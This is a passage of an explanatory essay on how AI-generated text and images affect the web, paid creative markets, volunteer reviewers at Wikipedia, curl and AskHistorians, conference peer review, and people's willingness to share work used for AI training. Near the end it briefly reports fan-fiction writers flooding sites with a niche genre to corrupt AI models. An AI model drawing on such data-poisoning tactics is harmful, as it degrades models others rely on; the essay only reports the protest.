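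Some of these figures cover all pages online, and others cover only new ones. Most old pages can't contain AI text, so they lower the share for the web as a whole. Pew's two figures are consistent if about three in ten English pages date from after ChatGPT's release, since 35 percent of 29 percent is about 10 percent. This check is rough because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's account of its methods, and those pages may not be typical.

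The 10 percent and 33 percent figures both describe the archive of English pages, so the age of the pages can't explain the gap. Pew counted every English page, including those with hardly any text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent of pages if they had done the same, which accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

The trends also differ. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stayed near half since early 2025, and suspects that companies stopped expanding because generated articles did badly in search. Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same period. If AI's share of new pages stayed at 50 percent, its share of the archive would keep rising, but by less each year as it approached 50 percent, so faster growth must have another cause. Site owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages, or AI may be spreading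 to pages that aren't articles, such as shop listings. In either case, AI's share of the web is far below what Europol, the European Union's police agency, forecast. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol expected in 2022 that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.

### Where the AI text is

AI text is most common on the sites that the rest of the web links to least. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, which scores a site higher when well-linked sites link to it. In the top group, about 900 sites including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom group. The two lowest groups consist mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They contain about 70 percent of all pages and account for nearly four fifths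 of the growth since 2021. AI text was on 29.5 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of university (.edu) and US government (.gov) pages.

Readers who browse by following links therefore see a smaller share of AI text than 24 percent. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time on the top group of sites, which hold only about 3 or 4 percent of the pages.

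AI text also isn't harmful in itself. If the dog walker had a chatbot write her price list, that probably harmed no one. But AI text can do harm by misleading readers, making work for volunteers who check submissions, degrading AI models later trained on it, or taking attention that human work would have received.

### How dilution works

Dilution happens when more items compete for the same attention, so each one gets less. Suppose readers open 1,000 pages about baking sourdough every day, and people have written 100 guides to it, so each guide gets ten readers. Then 300 generated guides appear that are just as easy to find, and readers can't tell the difference. Each guide now gets 2.5 readers, so the human authors have lost three quarters of their audience, although nobody prefers the generated guides. In the earlier inequality, n has fallen from 10 to 2.5, which reduces the reward for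 anyone who writes out of concern for readers.

The loss is smaller if the new guides attract new readers. If the total rose to 2,000 readers, each guide would get five. There is no loss if a search engine ranks the generated guides so low that nobody sees them. The effect of adding many generated works therefore depends on whether total demand grows and how well people or software sort the results, so researchers have to measure it separately in each market.

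### Self-published novels on Amazon

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied self-published genre fiction, such as romances and mysteries. Listing an e-book on Amazon costs almost nothing, and no editor decides what goes on sale. They took a random sample of 14,419 books released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles that hardly sold. They ran an AI detector on the full text of each book and matched the results to daily sales. Buyers were not told whether AI had written any part of these books.

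| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of revenue up to 90 days after release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 11.3% |

The average book in the last group earned about half as much as the average book with no AI text, but the group's share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by spring 2026. By then, these books also made up 31 percent of new entrants to the researchers' top-25 lists.

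From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled books with sales in the quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates dilution because the sample contains no books from before 2023. The number of books on sale was bound to grow from a very low start, and many of the older ones would have been selling only a few copies by 2026. Revenue per book would probably have fallen somewhat even without AI.

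The researchers also compared revenue over the same period for each book, from pre-orders to 90 days after release, which avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline can't be explained entirely by weak AI books pulling down the average. Revenue per book with no AI text rose only in fantasy, supernatural and horror, by 35 percent. AI arrived last in that genre and was least common there.

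This is consistent with dilution but far from proof of it. Genres differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, even though AI books were already multiplying that year. Most of the sampled books had no AI text, so human authors were also competing with more human books.

The extra books came from a minority of the people using AI. Of 824 author names that released a book with substantial AI text, 311 published more per month afterwards. A few published dozens of books a year.

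### An image marketplace that admitted AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, have better evidence about cause. They studied a large stock-image website that began accepting AI images in December 2022, provided that sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, the site kept AI images out of some markets, such as images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences to compare the markets that allowed AI images with those that didn't, before and after the change. The sample included more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers, according to Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

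| Outcome in markets that admitted AI images | Change relative to the other markets |
|---|---|
| Sellers active each month | +88% |
| Active sellers who did not use AI | −23% |
| New images each month | +78% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |
| Images sold | +39% |

The number of new images grew twice as much as sales, so each image was less likely to sell. Some buyers also actively chose the AI images, since sales of other images fell substantially while total sales rose. Buyers gained from the wider choice. Goldberg and Lam measured the quality of new images by predicted sales and found that it rose by about 2 percent, partly because weaker human artists left.

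In niche markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI. Human artists fared better in images of people, perhaps because the site requires legal consent from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to obtain for a generated face.

Sellers may have moved their effort from markets that barred AI to markets that admitted it, which would make the gap between the two larger than the effect of AI. The site was also unusually well protected against flooding, because it labelled AI images and had people check every submission for technical quality and originality. A site without those checks could see more crowding out and less improvement in quality.

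### What carries over to free sharing?

Both studies cover paid markets, where sellers leave when they no longer earn enough. People who answer questions for free have no income to lose, and may enjoy the work even if few people read it. The percentages therefore don't apply to Wikipedia or a hobby forum.

Free work still competes for attention, because readers' time is limited whether or not they pay. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited subscription is a partial test, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each book they borrow. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in the subscription. The genres may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that free access doesn't protect human work.

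Closer evidence comes from Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied artists there who did not take up AI as a main tool. After the launch of a prominent AI image generator, illustrators posted significantly fewer works, and they cut back most on subjects that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon. Comic artists cut back less, because comics need a consistent style, which was hard to achieve with the AI of the time. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations, and some illustrators responded by drawing a wider range of characters. Attention on Pixiv can help artists earn money, so this isn't pure volunteering either, but the study does show people posting less when generated work competes for the same viewers.

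Free sites also differ in how exposed they are to competition from generated work. A photo-sharing site is like the image marketplace, with many similar works competing in one set of search results. Wikipedia normally has one article per subject in each language, so generated articles can compete with its articles only outside the site, mainly in search results.

### Why readers might gain

People who share material for free often want it to be useful, and by that standard a flood of AI-generated work could be an improvement if it gives readers more choice. The image marketplace is good evidence for this, particularly in niche markets that human artists had served poorly. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that book buyers may gain from greater variety and lower prices, but call the overall effect on welfare unclear. Lower prices matter less on the open web, where reading is already free,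 so the equivalent gain there would be pages on subjects that nobody had written about.

AI also helps people who know a subject but struggle to write about it in a second language. A Portuguese mechanic can explain a repair in Portuguese and publish it in good English, and Visokay and colleagues would count that page as AI text. Among pages that combine English with another language, the AI share rose by 2.7 percentage points a year up to January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards, the largest acceleration of any language group. Translation could explain some of this, but a page's language label may reflect only a menu or footer, so it is weak evidence about who is writing.

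Google may filter out much less AI text than it appears to, because its top results include many older pages. Graphite says AI articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT, which would mean that few people see them. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports Graphite's 2025 figures, in which people wrote 86 percent of top Google results and 82 percent of the articles that chatbots cited. AI wrote about half of new articles, but it is fairer to compare top results with all pages, old and new. Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that about 16 percent of English pages contained AI text in January 2025, only slightly more than the 14 percent of top results that people didn't write. This comparison is rough because the two studies define AI text differently.

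Amazon's rankings filter AI text somewhat better. Books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but 10 percent of the best-selling 5 percent. The ranking depends on what buyers choose, so it could keep working as long as most buyers can tell which books they like. This kind of filter favours authors who already have readers. It helps occasional contributors less, because a search engine has little to distinguish a first page with no links, votes or visits from the generated pages around it.

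## What does a flood of AI submissions cost the volunteers who check them?

Anyone can now generate a plausible encyclopedia article, bug report or history answer in seconds. Somebody who knows the subject still has to read it, open the sources and decide whether it is right, and that takes about as long as it ever did. In a bookshop, buyers sort the good from the bad. Wikipedia, open-source projects and the stricter Reddit groups leave much of that work to volunteers, whose cost depends on how much of what arrives is any good:

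checking time per good item = checking time per item ÷ share of items that are good

If each submission takes 30 minutes to check and half are good, volunteers spend 60 minutes for every one they can use. If only a fifth are good, they spend 150 minutes, even though the good submissions are no worse than before.

Suppose ten volunteers give four hours a week each, enough to check 80 items. The site receives 60 items a week, 30 of them good, so the volunteers can check everything and have ten hours to spare. Then another 90 items start arriving each week, all AI-generated and bad. The volunteers can still check only 80, and if they can't tell which to open first, they find about 16 good ones. The site now publishes about half as much good work, though it receives as much as before.

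Anyone may submit, so volunteers' time runs out like any other common-pool resource. Somebody who spends 30 seconds generating a submission uses up 30 minutes of another person's time and loses none of their own to the checking, which gives them the same incentive to overuse the resource that Hardin's herders had.

### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

English Wikipedia tightened its rules twice in four months. A guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), only told editors not to generate new articles from scratch. Its replacement bars AI-generated text from both new and existing articles, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided it adds no content. Editors passed the rule by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia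 bans AI generated articles*. The German edition had adopted a broad ban in February with a majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Checking still takes time under a ban on AI text. Volunteers no longer have to show that a passage is wrong, but they do have to show that a machine wrote it, which is hard. People sometimes write in the style that detectors associate with AI, so English Wikipedia doesn't accept a high detector score as sufficient grounds for speedy deletion, which lets an administrator remove a page without a long discussion. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how members of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group formed in 2023, look for suspicious phrasing, then compare each claim with its source and go through the same editor's other recent additions.

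Checking the sources takes the most time because they are often real, so volunteers have to read them to find out whether they support the text. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real publications in German and French, but neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different species.

AI-generated text can also reach Wikipedia through the sources it cites. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Checking 30,000 references at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. In *IA et faux médias*, Truong (2026) announced that the charity Wikimédia France and Next were working together on a moderation tool aimed at such sites.

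### When the bug reports became accurate

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. He and a small team check the reports of possible security flaws that outsiders send in. He works on curl full-time and some colleagues are also paid, but the team is too small to handle a sudden increase in reports.

For years curl paid a bounty for confirmed flaws, and during 2025 the number of reports made up by chatbots grew sharply. Stenberg (2025) wrote in a weekly email of December 20 that the project had received twelve reports through its usual channel in one week that month and confirmed none. LWN, a Linux news site, lists what he tried. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public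 shaming helped a little. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying bounties.

In March the invented reports largely disappeared, but the workload got worse. Nearly every report still came from someone using AI, but most were now accurate. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that 15 to 16 percent of reports were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. His later figures show that far more of the other reports were now genuine bugs.

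| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier count of bounty reports | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Earlier in 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 42% |
| 45 reports from an AI scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The top row comes from Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. If a "good" report is one that identified a real problem, the good share rose from 35 percent to about 58 percent, and the formula implies that the checking time per good report fell by 40 percent. But Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. So if each report took as long to check as before, the total checking time rose at least fourfold.

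The formula also leaves out the work that follows checking in software projects. A Wikipedia volunteer who finds that an edit is good can leave it alone, but a curl maintainer who confirms a report then has to write a patch, trace when the flaw entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. Accurate reports can therefore exhaust maintainers faster than nonsense, which they can simply reject. When Stenberg asked other maintainers whether they saw the same trend, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did.

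The team took a break from vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because maintainers could return to reviewing features and improving the code. He had promised that paying customers would still get support during the break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He took this as a sign that companies weren't worried, though free-riding could also explain it.

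Since October 26, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This brings in more people to check reports instead of turning reports away, but it gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before the fix comes out. Stenberg admits in *Tag Archives* that each report takes as much work as before, and he hopes only to share that work among more people.

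Refusing all AI reports would have left curl's users worse off. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's AI scanner, reported one of the project's most serious flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. But when curl enrolled in the scanning service, the first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five. Most of the others were real bugs that no user had run into. Some reports included proposed code changes, a few of them almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

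### Moderators and the speed of a bad answer

Volunteers on Reddit also have to check answers quickly, because earlier answers collect more upvotes and Reddit then shows them to more people. An expert may need an afternoon to write about the causes of a war, while a generated answer can appear within a minute and get most of the votes.

Moderators of AskHistorians, a Reddit group that promises in-depth answers from people who know the subject, delete everything that falls short, including jokes and bare links. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates the group, describes how AI submissions have added to their work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Moderators used to judge only whether an answer showed expertise. Now they also have to judge whether a person wrote it, which leaves them less time to check for expertise, and that check is why readers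 trust the group.

Company rules do little to reduce this work for moderators. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 large social platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds had explicit rules on AI content. Most of those platforms applied existing rules on harmful material to generated posts or asked users to label them. A polite, confident but wrong answer about the Ottoman Empire breaks neither kind of rule, so the group's volunteer moderators have to catch it.

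### Twice as many papers to review

Researchers review one another's papers for conferences and journals, usually without pay, and AI now writes papers too. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The selection committee has 99 members, so the load has risen from about eight papers per member to about 17, before counting the several readers each paper needs.

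STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also reports that submissions rose 50 and 66 percent at two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The committee worries less about false results than about authors who can't explain their own papers, since AI can now solve important open problems for people who don't understand them.

STOC's new rules try to restore some of the cost of submitting:

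- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and every author must be a named human.
- Authors must post the paper publicly.
- An author must record a 20 to 30 minute talk about the paper and appear in the recording.

Authors may use AI if they disclose substantive use. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video is a clever requirement because it takes the author hours and the reviewer a few minutes, which reverses the usual imbalance. The limit of five papers per person is weaker because it doesn't restrict how many people submit, and submissions doubled in spite of it. Some of that growth is surely good research that AI helped people finish sooner, but reviewers have to read that too.

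FOCS, another leading theory conference, is also considering changes. Its organisers opened a survey (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio 2026, *FOCS community survey*) after a lively discussion of the review process and conference format at their November meeting.

### Why barriers hit honest newcomers

Volunteers who can't check every submission have to guess which ones to trust from signs such as a contributor's history, writing style and familiarity with the site's customs. A regular with 500 accepted edits passes easily. A retired engineer making her first edit has no history, doesn't know the citation format, and may have used a chatbot to tidy her English, so to a tired moderator her edit looks like the AI submissions flooding the site.

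Even careful moderators will accuse many innocent people when most submissions are honest. Gilbert puts the AI-generated share of Reddit at around 5 percent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are AI-generated, and moderators catch 80 percent of those but wrongly suspect 2 percent of the human ones. They would remove 40 generated answers and 19 human ones, so almost a third of the people they accuse would be innocent.

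Gilbert writes that people publicly accused of being bots on AskHistorians are rarely bots and are often real experts, including a famous historian with a long record in the group. People who learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are accused more than their share. The moderators delete public accusations and hear appeals, but they have banned real people by mistake, and Gilbert has watched some of them leave for good.

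Barriers that take every newcomer the same amount of time have a similar bias. If a site makes every new member spend an hour reading rules and proving who they are, someone who then writes 100 answers has spent 36 seconds per answer. Someone with one good answer to give has to spend the whole hour on it, and will probably close the page. Spammers can spread the hour over thousands of posts. Limits on the number of submissions, like STOC's, don't have this problem because they only affect people who submit a lot. STOC's video requirement does burden an author with one paper and shaky spoken English, though authors can ask the chair for an exception. Wikipedia would lose the most from a high fixed barrier, because so much of its specialist knowledge comes from people who edit once or twice.

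### What happened when sites banned AI answers

Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, banned AI-written answers. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared 15 of the 18 with 85 communities that had no ban. They matched the communities on age, activity, answer rates and subject, and applied difference-in-differences to weekly data from November 30, 2022 to April 8, 2023. Results from an AI detector suggested that the share of AI answers fell sharply after the bans and rose slightly in the communities without bans.

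| Outcome after a ban | All communities | Outside science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | +13% | about +25% |
| Answers per question | no clear change | no clear change |
| Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 percentage points | −6.7 percentage points |

After the AI bans, people asked more questions in communities outside science and technology, especially on subjects where AI was unreliable or where they wanted contact with a person. Answers that satisfied the asker came more slowly, probably because contributors had been using AI to write them. Questions and answers also became longer. None of these three changes was detectable in science and technology communities.

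People who needed quick answers were probably worse off. A community that got 100 questions a week and solved 20 of them within eight hours would instead get 125 and solve about 16 (13 percent) that quickly, leaving a longer queue. A community that values good conversation might accept that trade, but one that exists to fix urgent problems might not.

The communities chose the bans themselves, so they may have been changing anyway, and several bans began so early that there was little prior data for comparing trends. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier study of communities dominated by Stack Overflow, where questions and answers both fell after the ban. The models were from early 2023 and were poor at reasoning. With today's models, a ban would slow communities down more and be harder to enforce. None of the three outcomes measures the hours moderators spent enforcing the rule.

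### Can AI do the checking?

The formula can also be used to judge tools that speed up checking. If one fifth of submissions are good, a tool that halves the time per check reduces the checking time per good submission from 150 minutes to 75, which is still more than the original 60. To get back to 60, the tool would have to cut each check from 30 minutes to 12.

Filtering submissions before volunteers check them can save more time. If 20 of 100 submissions are good, and a filter discards 80 percent of the bad ones and mistakenly discards 5 percent of the good ones, volunteers check 35 and find 19 good ones. They spend about 55 minutes for each good one they find, which is less time than before the flood, but the filter rejects one honest contributor in 20 without anyone looking at the work. English Wikipedia's rule on detector scores avoids part of this harm but gives up part of the time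 saved.

Tools do best on narrow tasks. Software can match footnotes against Next's list of AI-generated news sites by address alone, without judging the prose, though a person still has to find a better source. A Wikipedia volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for citations that don't support the claim, the check that takes longest. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the cleanup project, says the tool still makes mistakes, so it can help volunteers decide where to look first but can't replace their check of the source.

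In software, AI has made one part of checking much easier. Reports to curl now often include a working demonstration of the fault, which used to take a reporter real effort and now takes a prompt or two. A maintainer can run it to see whether the fault exists, but deciding whether the fault matters is still slow. Stenberg finds that AI models and human reporters are both bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. AI models also write hundreds of lines where a short paragraph would do, so maintainers have more to read.

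Conferences are trying AI for both authors and reviewers. STOC 2026 offered authors automated feedback before they submitted, so that they could fix errors without using any reviewer's time. For 2027, STOC's reviewers may use AI to check correctness and search earlier work, but must judge the paper themselves. AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference, releases an AI review to authors along with the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers*. A model may be able to find the gap in a proof faster than a professor, but STOC still leaves it to its 99 committee members to decide whether the theorem is worth one of the conference's places.

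## Do people share less when their work is used to train AI?

Some people share less because they object to AI companies training models on their work, even if they have as many readers as before. They may dislike that a company profits from work they gave away, or fear that a model will learn to imitate them. In the earlier example, the programmer who valued a stranger's dollar at 30 cents just broke even on the second hour of work on her guide. If helping an AI company bothers her as much as losing a dollar would, she won't put in that hour, even though she would still have all 1,000 readers.

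Stack Overflow's figures can't show whether people share less because their work trains AI, since the chatbots that learned from the site's answers also drew away its users. A better test would be a site that began offering its contributors' work for AI training while their audience stayed the same. Two picture-sharing sites come close to meeting these conditions.

### Photographers on Unsplash

Photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free, including businesses. In the summer of 2020 the site released 25,000 of its roughly six million images as a dataset for commercial use, including AI training. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and three colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work wasn't. The two groups had behaved alike before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from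 Esade, the business school where Staub works. Afterwards, the included photographers uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images than the others and were significantly more likely to leave the site.

No image generator in 2020 was good enough to take their viewers, so competition probably doesn't explain the early part of the fall. The photographers had already agreed to let businesses use their pictures for free. The researchers didn't ask them why they cut back, but money seems to have mattered. Professionals and people with more images in the dataset reacted more strongly than casual contributors. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. The release may have made them notice that their pictures were valuable.

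The reduction grew after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and from then on fear of competition and objections to training are hard to tell apart. Unsplash also chose the images itself, so the included photographers may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later uploads. But photographers outside the dataset could read the same news, and if some of them cut back in case their work was used next, the 40 percent estimate is too low for the effect of the dataset's release.

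The collection as a whole changed much less. The researchers estimate that over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by around 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent. The effect was probably smaller because most photographers weren't in the dataset. If the included photographers had supplied a twentieth of all uploads, for example, a 40 percent cut in their uploads would have reduced the total by only 2 percent. A site that offered everyone's work for training could lose far more, unless people mind less when they aren't singled out.

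### Digital artists on DeviantArt

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt, one of the largest online art sites, launched an AI image generator called DreamUp and by default made every artwork on the site available for training it. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,388 digital artists and 559 artists who make physical things such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. No artist in either group labelled any work as AI-generated. The craft artists served as the comparison group because image generators can easily imitate a digital painting but can't make a necklace.

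| Digital artists relative to craft artists, after the launch | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Works posted on DeviantArt | −21% | Yes |
| Works posted on DeviantArt by artists also on Instagram | −24% | Weakly |
| Works the same artists posted on Instagram | −6% | No |
| Views per work on DeviantArt | +2% | No |

The digital artists had been posting 1.43 works a month on average, so a 21 percent cut is about one work fewer every three months. A second method gave a fall of 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both figures could be too low, because the data leaves out artists who closed their accounts before Lin collected it.

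Lin infers from the views that the artists weren't reacting to a smaller audience, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in views of nearly a quarter. The Instagram result is more persuasive. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had all opened to the public earlier in 2022. If competition from AI pictures in general had discouraged digital artists, they should have posted less everywhere, but they cut back mainly on the site that had offered their work for training.

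After two days, DeviantArt changed its default so that artists' work was excluded from training unless they opted in. Artists still posted less on average through the end of 2023, which suggests that they had stopped trusting the site. Similarly, among Chinese art sites, activity fell on Lofter after it launched an image generator and rose on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art, according to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026). An earlier version of that research, which Lin cites, found that artists posted 40 to 50 percent less on Lofter, and that the drop continued after the generator was gone. In their posts, the artists worried about copyright, being replaced, and the poor quality of AI pictures. The 21 percent figure for DeviantArt probably reflects a similar mixture of concerns, so it overstates the effect of training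 alone.

The artists who cut back on DeviantArt didn't hold back their best work, and popular artists cut back about as much as others. The photographers who left Unsplash didn't post more on Instagram either. The two studies therefore show that people shared fewer pictures on these sites, not that they made fewer. The public still loses pictures it could freely reuse. A teacher can put an Unsplash photograph in a free worksheet, but she would need permission if the photograph were only on Instagram.

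### Does this carry over to text, code and encyclopedias?

Pictures are probably an extreme case. Anyone can ask an image generator for a picture in a named artist's style, but hardly anyone would want an answer in the style of a particular Stack Overflow user, and Wikipedia articles shouldn't have a personal style, so fear of imitation should matter less on those sites. Most of their contributors also post only once or a few times, which makes them more like Unsplash's casual photographers than its professionals. Programmers who answer questions to build a reputation may be closer to the professionals.

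Both art sites also told their users what they were doing. Crawlers usually collect text without telling the writers, who may not react if they never find out. Stack Overflow did announce its 2024 deal with OpenAI, and some users tried to withdraw their work. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that they couldn't delete posts, so some replaced their answers with protest messages, and one said the site had suspended them for it. Others asked why ChatGPT couldn't credit its sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

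Nobody seems to have measured how much the protest reduced new answers. Questions had already been falling steeply. One protester, Greenhalgh, describes in *Stack Exchange and digital labor* deciding to delete his posts and close his accounts, but he hadn't been active on the sites recently. Departures like his do more to shrink the archive than to reduce new posts.

Fiction writers object strongly too, though some keep publishing. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled authors, quotes one who had few readers to lose and whose community rejects AI anyway. This writer said "the only practical effect was making me angry that my work was stolen". Fan fiction writers, who borrow characters from existing books and shows and mostly publish for free, were angry enough to write more. In a marathon called "Knot in My Name", they tried to flood sites with a niche erotic genre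 to corrupt the models, according to Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI*.

In open-source software, some projects have responded by refusing AI-written contributions. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that the maintainer of Shoelace, a set of web page components, asked contributors not to use AI code, partly because of doubts about the ethics and licensing of the training data. Shoelace's own code stayed open, so the public lost only the contributions the project turned away.

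After GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot in October 2021, overall contributions to open-source projects rose in languages it supported, such as Python, relative to languages it didn't, such as R. This is good evidence that Copilot helped people write code, but poor evidence about resentment, because programmers in both groups could object to a model trained on public code. The comparison of Wikipedia's language editions after ChatGPT's release found no fall in editing, but it has the same weakness, because editors in countries without ChatGPT could also resent the training. The effect of resentment on encyclopedias is still unknown, but it is probably smaller than on Unsplash, because editors expect companies to reuse their text and have no pictures to sell.

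### What did open sharing promise?

Whether contributors have a fair complaint depends partly on what they agreed to. In *Wait, not like that*, the writer Molly White argues that people who release work under free licences have to accept uses they dislike. A licence that excluded every unwelcome use would no longer be free, and stricter licences may achieve little because AI companies already train on work whose owners reserve all rights. White doesn't think it matters whether a child reads a Wikipedia editor's explanation of compound interest on Wikipedia or hears it from ChatGPT, as long as the child learns from it.

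White thinks the main danger is that AI companies will starve the projects they draw on by overloading their servers and giving answers without credit, so users never visit the projects and become editors or donors. Contributors who respond with paywalls and logins make things worse for the people they meant to help.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most widely used free licences for text and pictures, also says in *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) that copyright is "not the main event", because machines mostly use the facts and ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect.

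The evidence supports White's worry that contributors will wall off their work. Photographers moved to a paid service. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the largest fan-fiction archive, suggests restricting stories to registered users in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. In a January 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, members had 46 percent fewer images publicly visible online, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*, which attributes the fall to fear of scraping. But most of them had also lost commissions to AI, so some may have had less new work to show.

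White's view that training is harmless in itself fits the evidence less well. Photographers left Unsplash in 2020 even though AI answers weren't replacing visits to the site. They may have been wrong to object to the training, since they had agreed to free commercial use, but the site still lost their pictures.

The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes goes further than White and denies that sharing creates any obligation. When Creative Commons proposed that those who benefit from the commons should give back if they can, Downes (2025) replied that this was exchange, not sharing, and would turn the commons into a marketplace. He also rejects the claim that AI companies broke a "social contract" by taking pages without sending visitors. He points out that search traffic brings in money only for sites with advertising, and that it costs him money. He is glad when people read his work elsewhere,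 and would like AI to credit an idea that came from him, but doesn't think he is owed that credit.

But Downes's point about advertising answers only the publishers' complaint, not the volunteers'. Nottingham, an engineer who works on web standards, describes people who put material online to help others and find that it benefits large corporations. They had an idea of whom they were helping and never expected visits in return.

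Downes is right that nobody signed a contract, and that existing work is still there after a company trains on it. But whether people keep contributing depends on what they expect in return, even if nobody promised it to them. His own attitude shows that resentment isn't inevitable. Someone who values readers equally wherever they find the work has no reason to stop writing when AI passes it on. His tolerance depends on crawlers not overwhelming his sites, however, and in *AI bots are destroying Open Access* Downes reports trouble keeping them running under the load.

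### Could AI be a reason to publish?

AI might also encourage people to share more by finding readers for obscure writing. Publishing a post that few people need can waste readers' time, because they can't tell whether it is useful until they have read it. Suppose a post takes five minutes to read and saves one reader in 1,000 an hour. If 1,000 people read it, they spend about 83 hours to save one. An AI model that had read the post could recommend it to ten people who are likely to need it. If five of them found it useful, the ten would spend 50 minutes in total and save five hours, which would make the post worth publishing.

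The librarian argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet that AI models work this way, or that anyone publishes more because of it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes the opposite in software, where AI favours tools that are already popular. A model that searches the web for each question should do better with obscure work than one relying on what it learned in training. Even then, ChatGPT's users rarely follow its links, so writers whose work it recommends might still think they have no readers.

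Writers don't necessarily welcome AI as a reader, either. In 2023 Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired the fan-fiction archive's legal committee, said she was excited that AIs were reading fan fiction. Her reason, according to Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, was that models would learn from contemporary writing as well as from old works in the public domain. Many of the archive's writers were outraged, Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reports. But Rosenblatt was praising models that learn from stories, while the librarian argument is about models that lead people to them. A writer who hates a machine imitating her story might be happy for one to recommend it.

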